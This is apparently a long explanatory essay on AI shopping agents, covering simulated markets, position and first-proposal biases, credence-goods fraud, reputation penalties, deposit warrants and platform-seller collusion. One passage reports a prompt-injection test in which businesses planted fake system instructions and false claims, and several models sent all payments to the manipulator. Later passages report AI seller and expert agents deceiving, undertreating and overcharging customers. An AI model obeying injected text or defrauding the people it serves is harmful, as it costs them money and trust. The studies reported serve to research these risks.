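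A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each of *n* shoppers misjudges the value of a wristband by a random amount, with an average of zero and a typical size of σ (the standard deviation). Let ρ be the correlation between any two shoppers' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The typical size of the whole group's average error is then

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The table applies this to a million shoppers whose individual errors are typically $20.

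| Correlation ρ | Typical error of the group's average |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.02 |
| 0.1 | $6.32 |
| 0.5 | $14.14 |
| 1 | $20.00 |

Independent errors cost individual shoppers money, but about as many shoppers overrate a product as underrate it, so its seller gains almost nothing overall. When shoppers make the same error, demand shifts towards particular sellers, who then have a reason to encourage the error.

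Human shoppers also favour products that rank highly or carry a badge, so their errors are partly correlated too. But people differ in tastes, memories and moods, so their errors are probably less correlated than those of a million copies of one model.

### What ACES measured

In ACES, their simulated shop, Allouah and colleagues copied eight Amazon listings in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and displayed each set in two rows of four. To estimate market shares, they ran each model 1,000 times per category, shuffling only the listings' positions. Some products, including the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers, had no sales. In a later version, from December 2025, Allouah and colleagues call this pattern "choice homogeneity" and add that the preferences behind it are unstable.

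This concentration isn't necessarily a mistake. The agents were told to buy for a typical person, so a model that found one good stapler had no reason to pick another. It is a problem if shoppers want different things and their agents buy them all the same product.

A second experiment tested what causes the agents' choices. In 500 scenarios per category, the researchers randomly changed each product's position, price, rating and number of reviews. They also attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, so better products were no more likely to get a label. They then estimated how much more a seller could charge without losing sales after each change.

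| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from bottom row to top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Number of reviews doubles | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The experiment rarely raised a price by more than about 80%, so the largest figures are extrapolations. Still, the platform controls two of the strongest influences, position and the "Overall Pick" label. With Gemini, that label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 42.6%. A 1% price rise reduced the sales of a product with a small market share by about 1.6 to 2.2%, which is similar to estimates for human shoppers.

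Some models also missed small improvements. In one test, eight products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. In similar tests with one cheaper product, the models' explanations sometimes mentioned the lower price but dismissed it as a display error or stated a preference for the "standard" price. A seller who makes a product slightly better or cheaper may therefore gain less than expected.

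Shoppers can change what an agent values by stating their priorities, but they can't easily remove its habits, such as favoring products in certain positions. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference with Claude or GPT-4.1 and only weakened the effect with Gemini. Replacing the web page with a plain ranked list of text didn't remove the effect either. Telling the agents to put price first changed their choices much more. With that instruction, a 10% price cut raised the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose a product by 165%, although position still mattered.

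### From a model's habit to a seller's sales

The three models favour different parts of the page. The next table uses the researchers' estimates to show how often each model would pick each position if all eight products were identical. Without position bias, each position would get 12.5% of picks. The last column shows the combined result if a third of shoppers used each model.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Equal mix |
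|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% | 20.7% |
| Top row, second | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% | 15.8% |
| Top row, third | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% | 18.5% |
| Top row, fourth | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Whole bottom row | 22.7% | 26.0% | 41.5% | 30.1% |

If everyone used GPT-4.1, the seller in the top left corner would make 37% of the sales with a product no better than the other seven. In an equal mix of the three models, its share falls to 21%, because the other two don't favour that corner. But all three favour the top row, so the bottom row still gets only 30% of sales instead of half. Using several models reduces only the effect of habits that differ between them.

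Averages from shuffled tests can hide position bias. Buecheler and colleagues warn that a model that always picks the first of two products will look indifferent between them if the test swaps their order equally often, because it will choose each one half the time. A shop may keep the same product in first place for thousands of purchases, so the bias doesn't average out. The platform could also use the bias to steer sales. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models this possibility, using a position bias based partly on ACES.

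The habits also change when developers update their models. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top. In the same update, one Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share. Gemini's preference for the top row grew significantly stronger between early August and late September 2025, although the model's name stayed the same.

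Differences between models also limit what a seller can gain by rewriting a listing. In the ACES rewriting test, only six of the 24 combinations of product category and model produced a statistically significant gain. The largest gains exceeded 20 percentage points, including one for a desk mat whose seller used GPT-4.1 to write a new title. The new title called the mat "large" and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" towards the front, without inventing any features. The mat's share rose by 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, 5.3 points with Claude and 2.0 points with Gemini, though the Gemini increase could have been chance.

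If shoppers were evenly divided among the three models, the new title would gain an average of 9.7 points. If they all used GPT-4.1, the title would gain more than twice as much. Sellers would therefore profit more from tailoring their text to a model's habits if that model were dominant than if shoppers used a variety of models.

Reviews could make an early advantage grow. Suppose two wristbands start with the same number of reviews, but a habit of GPT-4.1 makes it buy A 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. If buyers of both leave reviews at the same rate, A gets more of them, which raises its odds further. By the ACES estimates, the odds are multiplied by the ratio of A's reviews to B's, raised to the power 0.739. They stop rising once the ratio of sales matches the ratio of reviews, at

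1.5^(1/(1 − 0.739)) ≈ 4.7.

A would then make about 83% of the sales. With Claude, which gives less weight to the number of reviews, the same starting advantage would lead to only 67%. The power is below 1 for all three models, so the feedback has a limit, and two otherwise identical wristbands would drift back towards equal shares. The calculation assumes that one model makes every purchase and that neither seller responds.

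### A market with agents on both sides

In ACES, only the buyer is an agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which businesses have agents too. In the main experiments, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. The market had two versions, one with Mexican restaurants and one with home improvement contractors.

A purchase has four steps:

1. *Search.* The customer's agent writes a query and receives the names and descriptions of businesses.
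2. *Messages.* It asks some of them about details such as prices or parking.
3. *Proposals.* A business's agent answers and can send an order proposal, which lists items and prices.
4. *Payment.* The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating, and an order that lacks any of them counts as worthless. The researchers calculated a customer's surplus as

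U = V × F − P.

A customer's surplus is V × F − P, where V is what a suitable order is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. Suppose a customer wants flautas, which cost $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. If they pay $10 at a suitable restaurant, their surplus is $22 − $10 = $12. If the restaurant has no live music, they lose the $10. *Consumer welfare* is the total surplus of all the customers.

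With ordinary keyword search, most commercial models did better than picking a random restaurant with the right dishes or picking the cheapest one. When the researchers instead gave each agent the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. Bansal and colleagues name GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the closest, while a summary of the same project, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, names GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two Claude Sonnet models. The difference between the two kinds of search shows how much the agents depended on the search results.

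In these tests, giving agents more search results lowered consumer welfare, even though an agent can read a hundred results much faster than a person. The table gives approximate welfare in the restaurant market, where the best possible total was about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |
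| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |

(Microsoft's text gives 1,400 for GPT-5, but its chart and the paper's 44% fall both fit 1,100.) Contacting more businesses didn't help, since Gemini contacted all of them and still did worse than with three results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses. The replies fill the context window, and an early reply is more likely to be a bad offer that the agent accepts anyway. The researchers don't think this is inevitable, and a model that reasons for longer might avoid it.

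The researchers also used this market to test manipulation. Some businesses added false claims to their descriptions, such as a Michelin listing, 50,000 satisfied customers or food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others added text that imitated system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly unaffected, but Gemini was sometimes swayed by a fake emergency warning to avoid the other restaurants. GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 4B sent all their payments to the manipulator when its text contained fake instructions. Fake credentials and popularity claims also worked on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 4B, which are smaller open models.

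If a tenth of customers used GPT-4o and each chose one restaurant, a manipulator whose injection succeeded could take up to a tenth of the market, or all of it if every customer used GPT-4o.

### When the fastest offer wins

The strongest habit in the simulation was *first-proposal bias*, an agent's tendency to accept the first offer it receives without comparing it with others. The table shows how often the agents accepted the first, second and third proposals to arrive.

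| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but their smallest figure is 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 with contractors, where the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. These ratios are imprecise. All the percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each rate probably comes from only about 15 purchases, and a single different choice would change the ratio a lot.

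The businesses in a companion test on search order were identical. If they were identical here too, an agent lost nothing by taking the first offer. The bias toward the first offer leads to a worse deal when a better offer would have arrived later, which may have happened in the tests with longer search results.

Changing how an agent shops can replace one bias with another. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had strong position biases in ACES, where they picked directly from a page of complete listings. In the companion test, a simulated market, they chose each position in the search results about equally often. They sent messages before choosing, so the order of the replies mattered more than the order of the results.

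First-proposal bias could make speed more profitable than a better or cheaper product. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each buy a wristband from seller A or B through an agent that accepts the first offer 90% of the time, and both sellers earn $20 per sale. If B always answers second, it sells 100 wristbands and earns $2,000. Cutting its price by $10 would halve its profit per sale, and most agents would never compare the prices. If B became faster than A, it would sell 900 wristbands and earn $18,000.

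A has the same incentive. If both are equally fast, each sells 500 wristbands and earns $10,000. Suppose a faster system costs $5,000. Each cell gives A's profit and then B's, in thousands of dollars.

| | B stays slow | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays slow** | 10, 10 | 2, 13 |
| **A speeds up** | 13, 2 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma for any cost between 0 and $8,000, and at $5,000 both sellers end up with half what they had. Quality may also fall, because a seller who checks stock or tailors an offer takes longer than one who sends a standard proposal.

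Aldridge describes the same kind of race in financial markets, where firms pay for faster systems to trade on news before others can update their prices. A study of the London Stock Exchange found that such races last microseconds and account for a substantial share of trading. One way to stop them is to treat all orders that arrive within a short interval as simultaneous, although prices then react to news more slowly. A shopping agent could likewise wait a minute and then compare all the proposals it has received. Few people buying a wristband would mind the delay.

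For now, the race is mostly hypothetical. Most shopping agents in use read listings or web pages instead of asking sellers for offers, so a seller gains little by answering a second sooner.

### Agents that traded for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that traded real goods on behalf of people. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee received an agent and a budget of $100. The agents then posted items, bargained and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees. The employees exchanged the goods from one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

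The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. In these mixed runs, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Across all four runs, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12. One buyer bought the same broken bicycle from the same seller for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

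People hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of individual deals 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. If customers can't tell when their agent gets them a bad deal, they have little reason to switch agents, and the agent's developer has less reason to improve it.

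Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. The choice of model mattered more than the owner's bargaining instructions. But the participants were volunteers from an AI company trading second-hand goods with colleagues, and no professional seller was trying to exploit their agents.

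What users tell an agent about themselves can still affect how it shops, and sellers may be able to exploit this. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), agents discussed headphones with a seller's agent on behalf of invented customers, such as a consultant who travels often. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. Its estimate rose by an average of $1.00 for each extra dollar the customer was meant to be willing to pay, even though the shopping agent had never received a figure. When the agent instead had a numerical budget to keep secret, the estimate rose by only $0.21. Removing all personal details from the conversations did little to hide what the customer would pay, because the agent's questions revealed what kind of customer it was shopping for. A seller who learned to interpret one popular model's conversations this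 way could do the same to everyone who uses that model.

### What simulated shoppers can show

ACES and Magentic Marketplace test the same kind of AI models that real services use, so they can show directly how a model reacts to a label or a late offer. Researchers can also change one detail and repeat a purchase hundreds of times, which would be hard in a real shop. The simulations are therefore good for finding habits and comparing models. The exact numbers are less likely to hold for newer models, since all the models named in the two studies date from 2024 or 2025. ACES also left out models that reason at length before answering, and Magentic Marketplace limited GPT-5's reasoning in the tests with longer search results.

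The customers are the weaker part of the simulations. Magentic Marketplace represents each customer only as a list of requirements and a formula, so its welfare figures depend on the assumption that a meal without live music is worth nothing to a customer who requires it. Real people change their minds, accept substitutes and reject many of an assistant's suggestions. AI models also imitate real shoppers poorly. Buecheler and colleagues cite a test on 31,865 real online shopping sessions, in which the best model working from instructions alone predicted the shopper's next action only 11.86% of the time. The models also tended to buy more than the real shoppers.

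Agents can shift sales a great deal without any measurable drop in how much people value what they chose. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. A chatbot that actively promoted sponsored e-books persuaded far more people to choose them than sponsored placement in search results did. The researchers then let participants keep the book or take $1 instead, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep it. However, a choice over one dollar is a limited test of how much people value a book.

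Both simulations also leave out changes over time, so sellers don't learn from past sales and customers don't abandon an agent after a bad purchase. Sellers in some other simulated markets send something worse than they promised, but that can't happen in these two because neither has a delivery stage.

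## Markets where the agent cannot check quality before buying

An agent that shops from listings pays before the agent or its user has seen the product. Sellers who deliver worse products than they advertised harm their buyers and may also drive honest sellers out of business.

### How bad products drive out good ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how this can happen, using bad used cars ("lemons" in American slang) as the example. The same argument works for used wristbands. Suppose each one is worth between $0 and $200 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. Owners know what their own wristbands are worth, but buyers can't tell them apart, so every wristband has to sell at the same price.

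At a price of $100, only owners who value their wristbands at less than $100 will sell. Those wristbands are worth an average of $50 to their owners and $75 to buyers, so nobody will pay $100. If the price drops to $75, owners who value theirs at more than $75 withdraw, and the rest are worth an average of only $56.25 to buyers. At any price, the wristbands on offer are worth an average of three-quarters of that price to buyers, so none of them sell. If buyers could see the quality, every wristband could be sold, for an average gain of $50. Akerlof counts this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

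A manufacturer of new wristbands can choose their quality, but the problem is similar. If buyers judge all wristbands by the average, a manufacturer who pays for a better sensor gets little of the benefit. Ratings, guarantees and brand names keep most real markets from collapsing, but they developed among human buyers and sellers.

### When the buyer can't judge even afterwards

A *credence good* is one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023) gives medical services, car repairs and taxi rides as examples. A driver whose car works again doesn't know whether it needed the new part on the bill. By contrast, a person who buys a used car will probably discover its faults by driving it. A wristband that estimates blood oxygen is partly a credence good, since few owners can check the figure.

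Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 in every role. Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs $6 and fixes both kinds. Solving the problem is worth $10 to the customer. A customer who chooses not to enter the market receives $1.60.

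Experts post a price for each treatment before customers choose. They can then cheat in three ways:

- *Undertreatment* is giving the cheap treatment for a big problem.
- *Overtreatment* is giving the expensive treatment for a small problem.
- *Overcharging* is giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.

The study tested two rules that limit cheating. Under *liability*, the expert has to solve the problem, which prevents undertreatment. Under *verifiability*, the customer can see which treatment they received, which prevents overcharging.

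Verifiability also lets a careful customer tell from the prices whether an expert has a reason to cheat. At prices of $3 and $7, the expert earns $1 from either treatment, so has nothing to gain by choosing the wrong one. At $4 and $7, the expert earns $2 on the cheap treatment and $1 on the expensive one, so a selfish expert always gives the cheap one. The cheap treatment works only half the time, so the customer gets an average of $5 in value for $4. That $1 gain is less than they'd get by not buying.

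The AI customers missed this. In single-round markets, experts with no stated goal charged average prices of $4 and $7 under verifiability, and every customer bought from them. Without any rule, customers bought only from experts instructed to maximise the combined profit of both sides. Under liability, every customer bought, although selfish experts still overcharged them.

### Fraud near zero or near 100 per cent

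Erlei and Meub also ran markets that lasted 16 rounds, either with no rule or with verifiability. In half of them, customers could recognise an expert from one round to the next. They ran 15 markets for each combination of rule, goal and recognition, and compared the results with an earlier experiment on people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), which used almost the same setup. The table covers the markets with no rule where customers couldn't recognise experts. Profits are per person or agent per round.

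| Experts | Customers per active expert | Price paid | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Customer's profit | Expert's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | $5.35 | 73% | 79% | $1.21 | $2.36 |
| AI, no stated goal | 3.0 | $4.66 | 100% | 62% | $1.61 | $2.04 |
| AI, own profit | 3.2 | $3.95 | 100% | 99% | $2.50 | $1.31 |
| AI, fairness | 3.9 | $4.37 | 2% | 4% | $5.55 | −$0.01 |
| AI, combined profit | 3.5 | $3.43 | 6% | 7% | $6.23 | −$0.82 |

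People cheated often, but not always. The AI experts undertreated either almost every customer with a big problem or almost none, depending on a sentence in their instructions, probably because they were all copies of one model, while people differ in how honest they are. AI experts with no stated goal behaved much like selfish ones, so a business that leaves honesty out of its agent's instructions could get a dishonest agent.

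Trade was also far more concentrated. An AI expert with any customers typically had at least three of the four available. The customers were copies of one model too, and they mostly chose by price, so they tended to pick the same expert. Competition for customers kept prices below those in the human experiment. Despite the low prices, customers of the experts with no stated goal earned $1.61, almost exactly what they would have received by not trading.

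Customers did best when experts pursued fairness or combined profit, but those experts broke even or lost money. A business wouldn't keep using such an agent for long. With verifiability, fairness became more attractive because fair experts earned $0.85 a round, compared with $0.54 for selfish ones.

Rules and reputations that reduced cheating by human experts did little to stop the AI experts from cheating. Among human experts, verifiability reduced undertreatment from 73% to 53%, and also letting customers recognise experts reduced it to 36%. In both cases, AI experts with no stated goal still undertreated at least 99% of customers with big problems.

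The effects on total income are harder to interpret. Erlei and Meub report that with selfish experts, income fell from $15.20 to $9.80 a round when customers could recognise individual experts. But those experts undertreated every big problem whether or not customers could recognise them, and more customers took part when they could. Treating a small problem cheaply creates $8 of value and undertreating a big one destroys $2, whatever the price. The drop must therefore come from chance differences in how many customers had big problems, not from reputation. Other comparisons of income between rules may have the same flaw. Fraud rates are more reliable because the researchers calculated undertreatment from big problems alone.

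*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested whether customers could choose experts by their goals. Human experts could hand their decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and choose its goal, and many told it to maximise combined profit. When human customers could see the goals, they favoured these experts over selfish ones, and the market did better than one with only people. The improvement disappeared when the goals were hidden. The researchers guaranteed that the displayed goals were real, but a shopper in an actual market couldn't assume this.

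### What ratings can do

Ratings let buyers learn from earlier buyers' bad experiences, unless the seller can start again under another name. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested this with 12 AI buyers and 12 seller accounts trading used cars over 50 rounds. One dishonest seller controlled some of the accounts and advertised poor cars as better ones. When an account's share of positive reviews fell below 30%, the seller replaced it with a new one that started at 80%.

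Honest accounts' ratings stayed close to 100%, while those of the cheat's accounts fell to 40–50%. With three fake accounts, the cheat took less than 5% of revenue, whether the buyers used Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. With nine, it took 10–17%, though it held three-quarters of the accounts. But buyers also made fewer purchases, about six a round instead of ten. Some of that caution was sensible, since only three honest sellers were left. Karten and colleagues also found that buyers didn't make full use of the ratings.

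Ratings can also punish honest sellers, because satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for platforms that see complaints but can't check the claims behind them. After each round, a seller's reputation falls by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The threshold τ, about 7.5% in the researchers' tests, allows for mistaken complaints. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. They assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so fewer of its lies lead to complaints.

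Honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty. The rule also protected buyers by sending fewer of them to sellers with poor reputations. But on its own, the penalty hardly changed how much the AI sellers lied. They became more honest only when a drop in reputation also triggered a note in their instructions telling them to reconsider what they had just done. A platform can't normally add such a note to the instructions of a seller's own agent.

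The sellers had a strong incentive to lie. When Yang and colleagues showed AI buyers an honest listing and one with invented features for the same product, the buyers chose the one with invented features at least 80% of the time. The penalty for lying depends on cheated buyers complaining more often than satisfied ones, but buyers of a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after use, may not know they were cheated.

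### A deposit on each claim

A platform can make sellers put money behind a claim instead of waiting for ratings to build up. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested this in a simulation called TruthMarketTwin, with GPT-4o running ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. In one version, buyers had only ratings to go on. In the other, sellers could also back a claim with a *warrant*, a deposit they lose if a buyer challenges the claim and it proves false.

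A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The platform sets prices by advertised quality, and the deposit for claiming high quality is $8.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high | $6 | −$4 |
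| Does the same with a warrant, and the buyer challenges it | −$2 | $3 |

Without a deposit, a seller makes $2 more by passing off a low-quality product as high-quality than by selling a high-quality product honestly. If all sellers did this, buyers would lose $4 on each high-quality claim they believed and should stop buying those products. Only products honestly sold as low-quality would then sell. This collapse, which Akerlof described, would shrink the value created by each sale from $8 to $2. Buyers should switch to low-quality products once fewer than 62.5% of high-quality claims are true, because the certain $1 gain from a low-quality product is then more than they would gain on average by believing a high-quality claim.

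The $8 deposit reverses the incentive to cheat. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability q, a seller who lies earns an average of 6 − 8q dollars, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns when q is above 25%. Buyers have good reason to challenge false claims, because they see the true quality after purchase and can spend $1 to win $8.

The threshold is higher over a whole round. Each seller has $18 to spend on production, enough for nine low-quality products but only four high-quality ones. A seller earns $54 from nine successful frauds, but only $17 from honestly selling four high-quality products and one low-quality product. If deposits don't use up the production budget, buyers would have to challenge just over half of the false claims to make honesty more profitable.

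Lei and colleagues ran each version five times. The table gives the averages.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality products sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality products sold honestly | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low-quality products sold as high (counterfeits) | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total buyer utility | $776 | $1,485 |

Even with ratings alone, about 82.5% of claims of high quality were true, so buyers were right to keep buying. Every product sold whatever its seller's rating, so sellers had no financial reason to protect their reputations, but they cheated far less than expected given those incentives.

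Ratings also have less influence on a seller who is about to leave the market. Lei and colleagues asked the sellers to imagine that the market was closing after the current round, and every one chose to sell low-quality goods. In an older eBay study that they cite, sellers received 44% more negative feedback before they left the site. A deposit avoids this problem because the seller can lose it even on the last sale.

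However, no seller in the warrant version seems to have lost a deposit. The totals for seller profit and buyer utility add up only if each of the 14 counterfeits earned its seller the full $6 and cost its buyer $4. Warrants were optional and buyers bought everything on offer, so a seller could have kept selling counterfeits without one. The threat of losing a deposit therefore can't explain the whole improvement. The description of the warrant system in the sellers' instructions may have been enough to make GPT-4o more honest.

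The deposit itself deters fraud only if buyers refuse claims of high quality that come without a warrant. A cheat must then either risk the $8 or lose the sale. An honest seller gets the deposit back, so the warrant costs it nothing.

### Where warrants fall short

In the next test, sellers could exchange messages and saw bad news posted in their channel. Warrants almost eliminated counterfeits when the news was about higher platform fees (from 7.4 to 0) or an urgent debt (from 9.6 to 1.0). When it was about rivals cutting prices by 18–25%, counterfeits fell only from 9.8 to 8.0. The results varied so much between runs that this difference could easily be chance.

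Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war reduces the profit from honest sales, which weakens the incentive to be honest. But the platform fixed the prices in their simulation, so news of a price war didn't change anyone's profit. Even a real price cut would reduce honest and dishonest profits by the same amount. Cheating would still earn a seller an extra $2 per sale, and the $8 deposit would still outweigh that gain at a 25% chance of a challenge. The sellers seem to have reacted more to the news of a price war than to their financial incentives.

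The number of counterfeits also varied widely between sets of runs. With ratings alone, sellers who could exchange messages sold fewer than ten, compared with 45.8 for those who couldn't. In another set of ratings-only runs, sellers listed an average of 131.6. With only five runs per condition, the direction of the warrant's effect is more trustworthy than its size. The direction has some outside support, because Mehta and colleagues found that warrants also reduced cheating when AI sellers faced human buyers.

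GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. They aren't necessarily more honest by default, as the GPT-5.1 experts with no stated goal showed.

Fixed prices also leave out price competition, which is common. If sellers could set their own prices, a cheat could advertise a high-quality product for $3.90 and still make $1.90, while an honest seller would lose money at that price. Buyers who chose mainly by price, as GPT-5.1 did, would buy from the cheat. More careful buyers might take such a low price as a warning.

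The most important limit is that buyers in TruthMarketTwin can prove a false claim for $1. The deposit has to exceed the extra profit from cheating divided by the chance of losing it. With $2 of extra profit per sale, that means:

| Chance that a false claim costs the seller its deposit | Smallest deposit that removes the gain |
|---|---|
| 25% | $8 |
| 10% | $20 |
| 2% | $100 |

At 2%, an honest seller would have to tie up $100 to sell an $8 product. If the checks also went against honest sellers 3% of the time, they would lose an average of $3 in deposits per sale, out of a profit of $4. Warrants therefore suit claims that a simple test can settle, such as a wristband's battery life or depth rating. They would be much harder to use for blood-oxygen readings or car repairs. Liability has the same problem. It worked in Erlei and Meub's simulation because the simulation enforced it automatically,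 but they point out that real customers often can't prove that an expert cheated them.

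## When the platform's ranking and the sellers' text work together

In the simulations above, the platform enforced the rules and gained nothing from a bad purchase. A real platform may sell advertising or places in its rankings, so it can profit when an agent picks a paying seller's product. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, a January 2026 paper by Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University, models a platform and sellers that each learn to exploit the same agent's biases. "Vertical" means they operate at different levels of the market, unlike rival sellers. They never communicate and don't need to, because each only has to notice what raises its own income.

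### How the simulated agent chooses

The agent gives each product a score:

U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses.

Quality and price are on the same scale, so the buyer's surplus is quality minus price. The bonuses represent biases that ACES and other studies measured.

| Bonus | Size | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| One of the first three places | +0.90 | Platform |
| First place | a further +0.40 | Platform |
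| Last place | +0.15 | Platform |
| Badge such as "Top Pick" | +1.20 | Platform |
| Decoy (a worse alternative that makes this product look better) | +0.40 | Platform |
| Manipulative description | up to +1.50 | Seller |
| "Sponsored" label | −0.35 | Seller, by bidding |

Sellers choose a level of manipulation from 0 to 3, and each level can add as much as 0.50. The description has its full effect when it is listed first, but only about half that effect in the middle of the list.

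The agent doesn't always pick the highest score. It follows the *softmax* rule, under which the probability of choosing product i is

P(i) = exp(Uᵢ) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(Uₙ)).

Every product has some chance, and each extra point of score multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

Suppose a good wristband has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, and a poor one has a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32. The good one gives its buyer a surplus of 0.41, while the poor one costs 0.12 more than it is worth. Without bonuses, their scores are −0.012 and −0.066, so the agent would choose the good one only 51% of the time. If the platform puts the poor one first and the good one fourth, the poor one's score rises to 1.234 and it gets 78% of their combined sales. If they swap places, the good one gets 79%.

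### What happens when both sides learn

These two wristbands match the best and worst of the six products in Affonso's simulation. One platform ranks the six sellers' products, and one agent buys a product in each round. The platform chooses how much the ranking favors bids over quality, which product gets the badge, and whether to add a decoy. Each seller chooses a level of manipulation and bids 0, 1 or 2 for a higher ranking.

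The platform and sellers use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward. They mostly repeat what has worked best and occasionally try something else. Each trial lasts 20,000 rounds, and the results are averages over the last 8,000 rounds of 100 trials.

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change from the fair market |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fair market: ranking by quality, no manipulation) | 0.303 | – |
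| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Only the sellers, with ranking by quality | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects added up, buyers would lose 27.0% and gain 9.6%, for a net loss of 17.4%. The actual loss is more than twice as large because the platform's ranking changes the effect of the sellers' text. The sellers' learning adds 0.030 to consumer surplus when the ranking follows quality, but subtracts 0.031 when the platform learns too.

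In the formula, manipulation works best for the product ranked first, and ranking by quality puts the best product there, which would explain the gain. If all six sellers manipulate as much as they can, the best product's share of sales rises from 61% to 71%, and consumer surplus is about 0.337, close to the simulation's 0.333. Affonso instead argues that better sellers earn more per sale and can therefore afford more manipulation, but that can't be the reason, because manipulation costs nothing in the simulation.

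In a real market, manipulation costs money, and the sellers with the most to spend on it may not be the best. A manufacturer that puts a cheaper sensor in its wristband has more money left for marketing. Even in the simulation, the worst seller keeps 84% of its price as profit, compared with 69% for the best.

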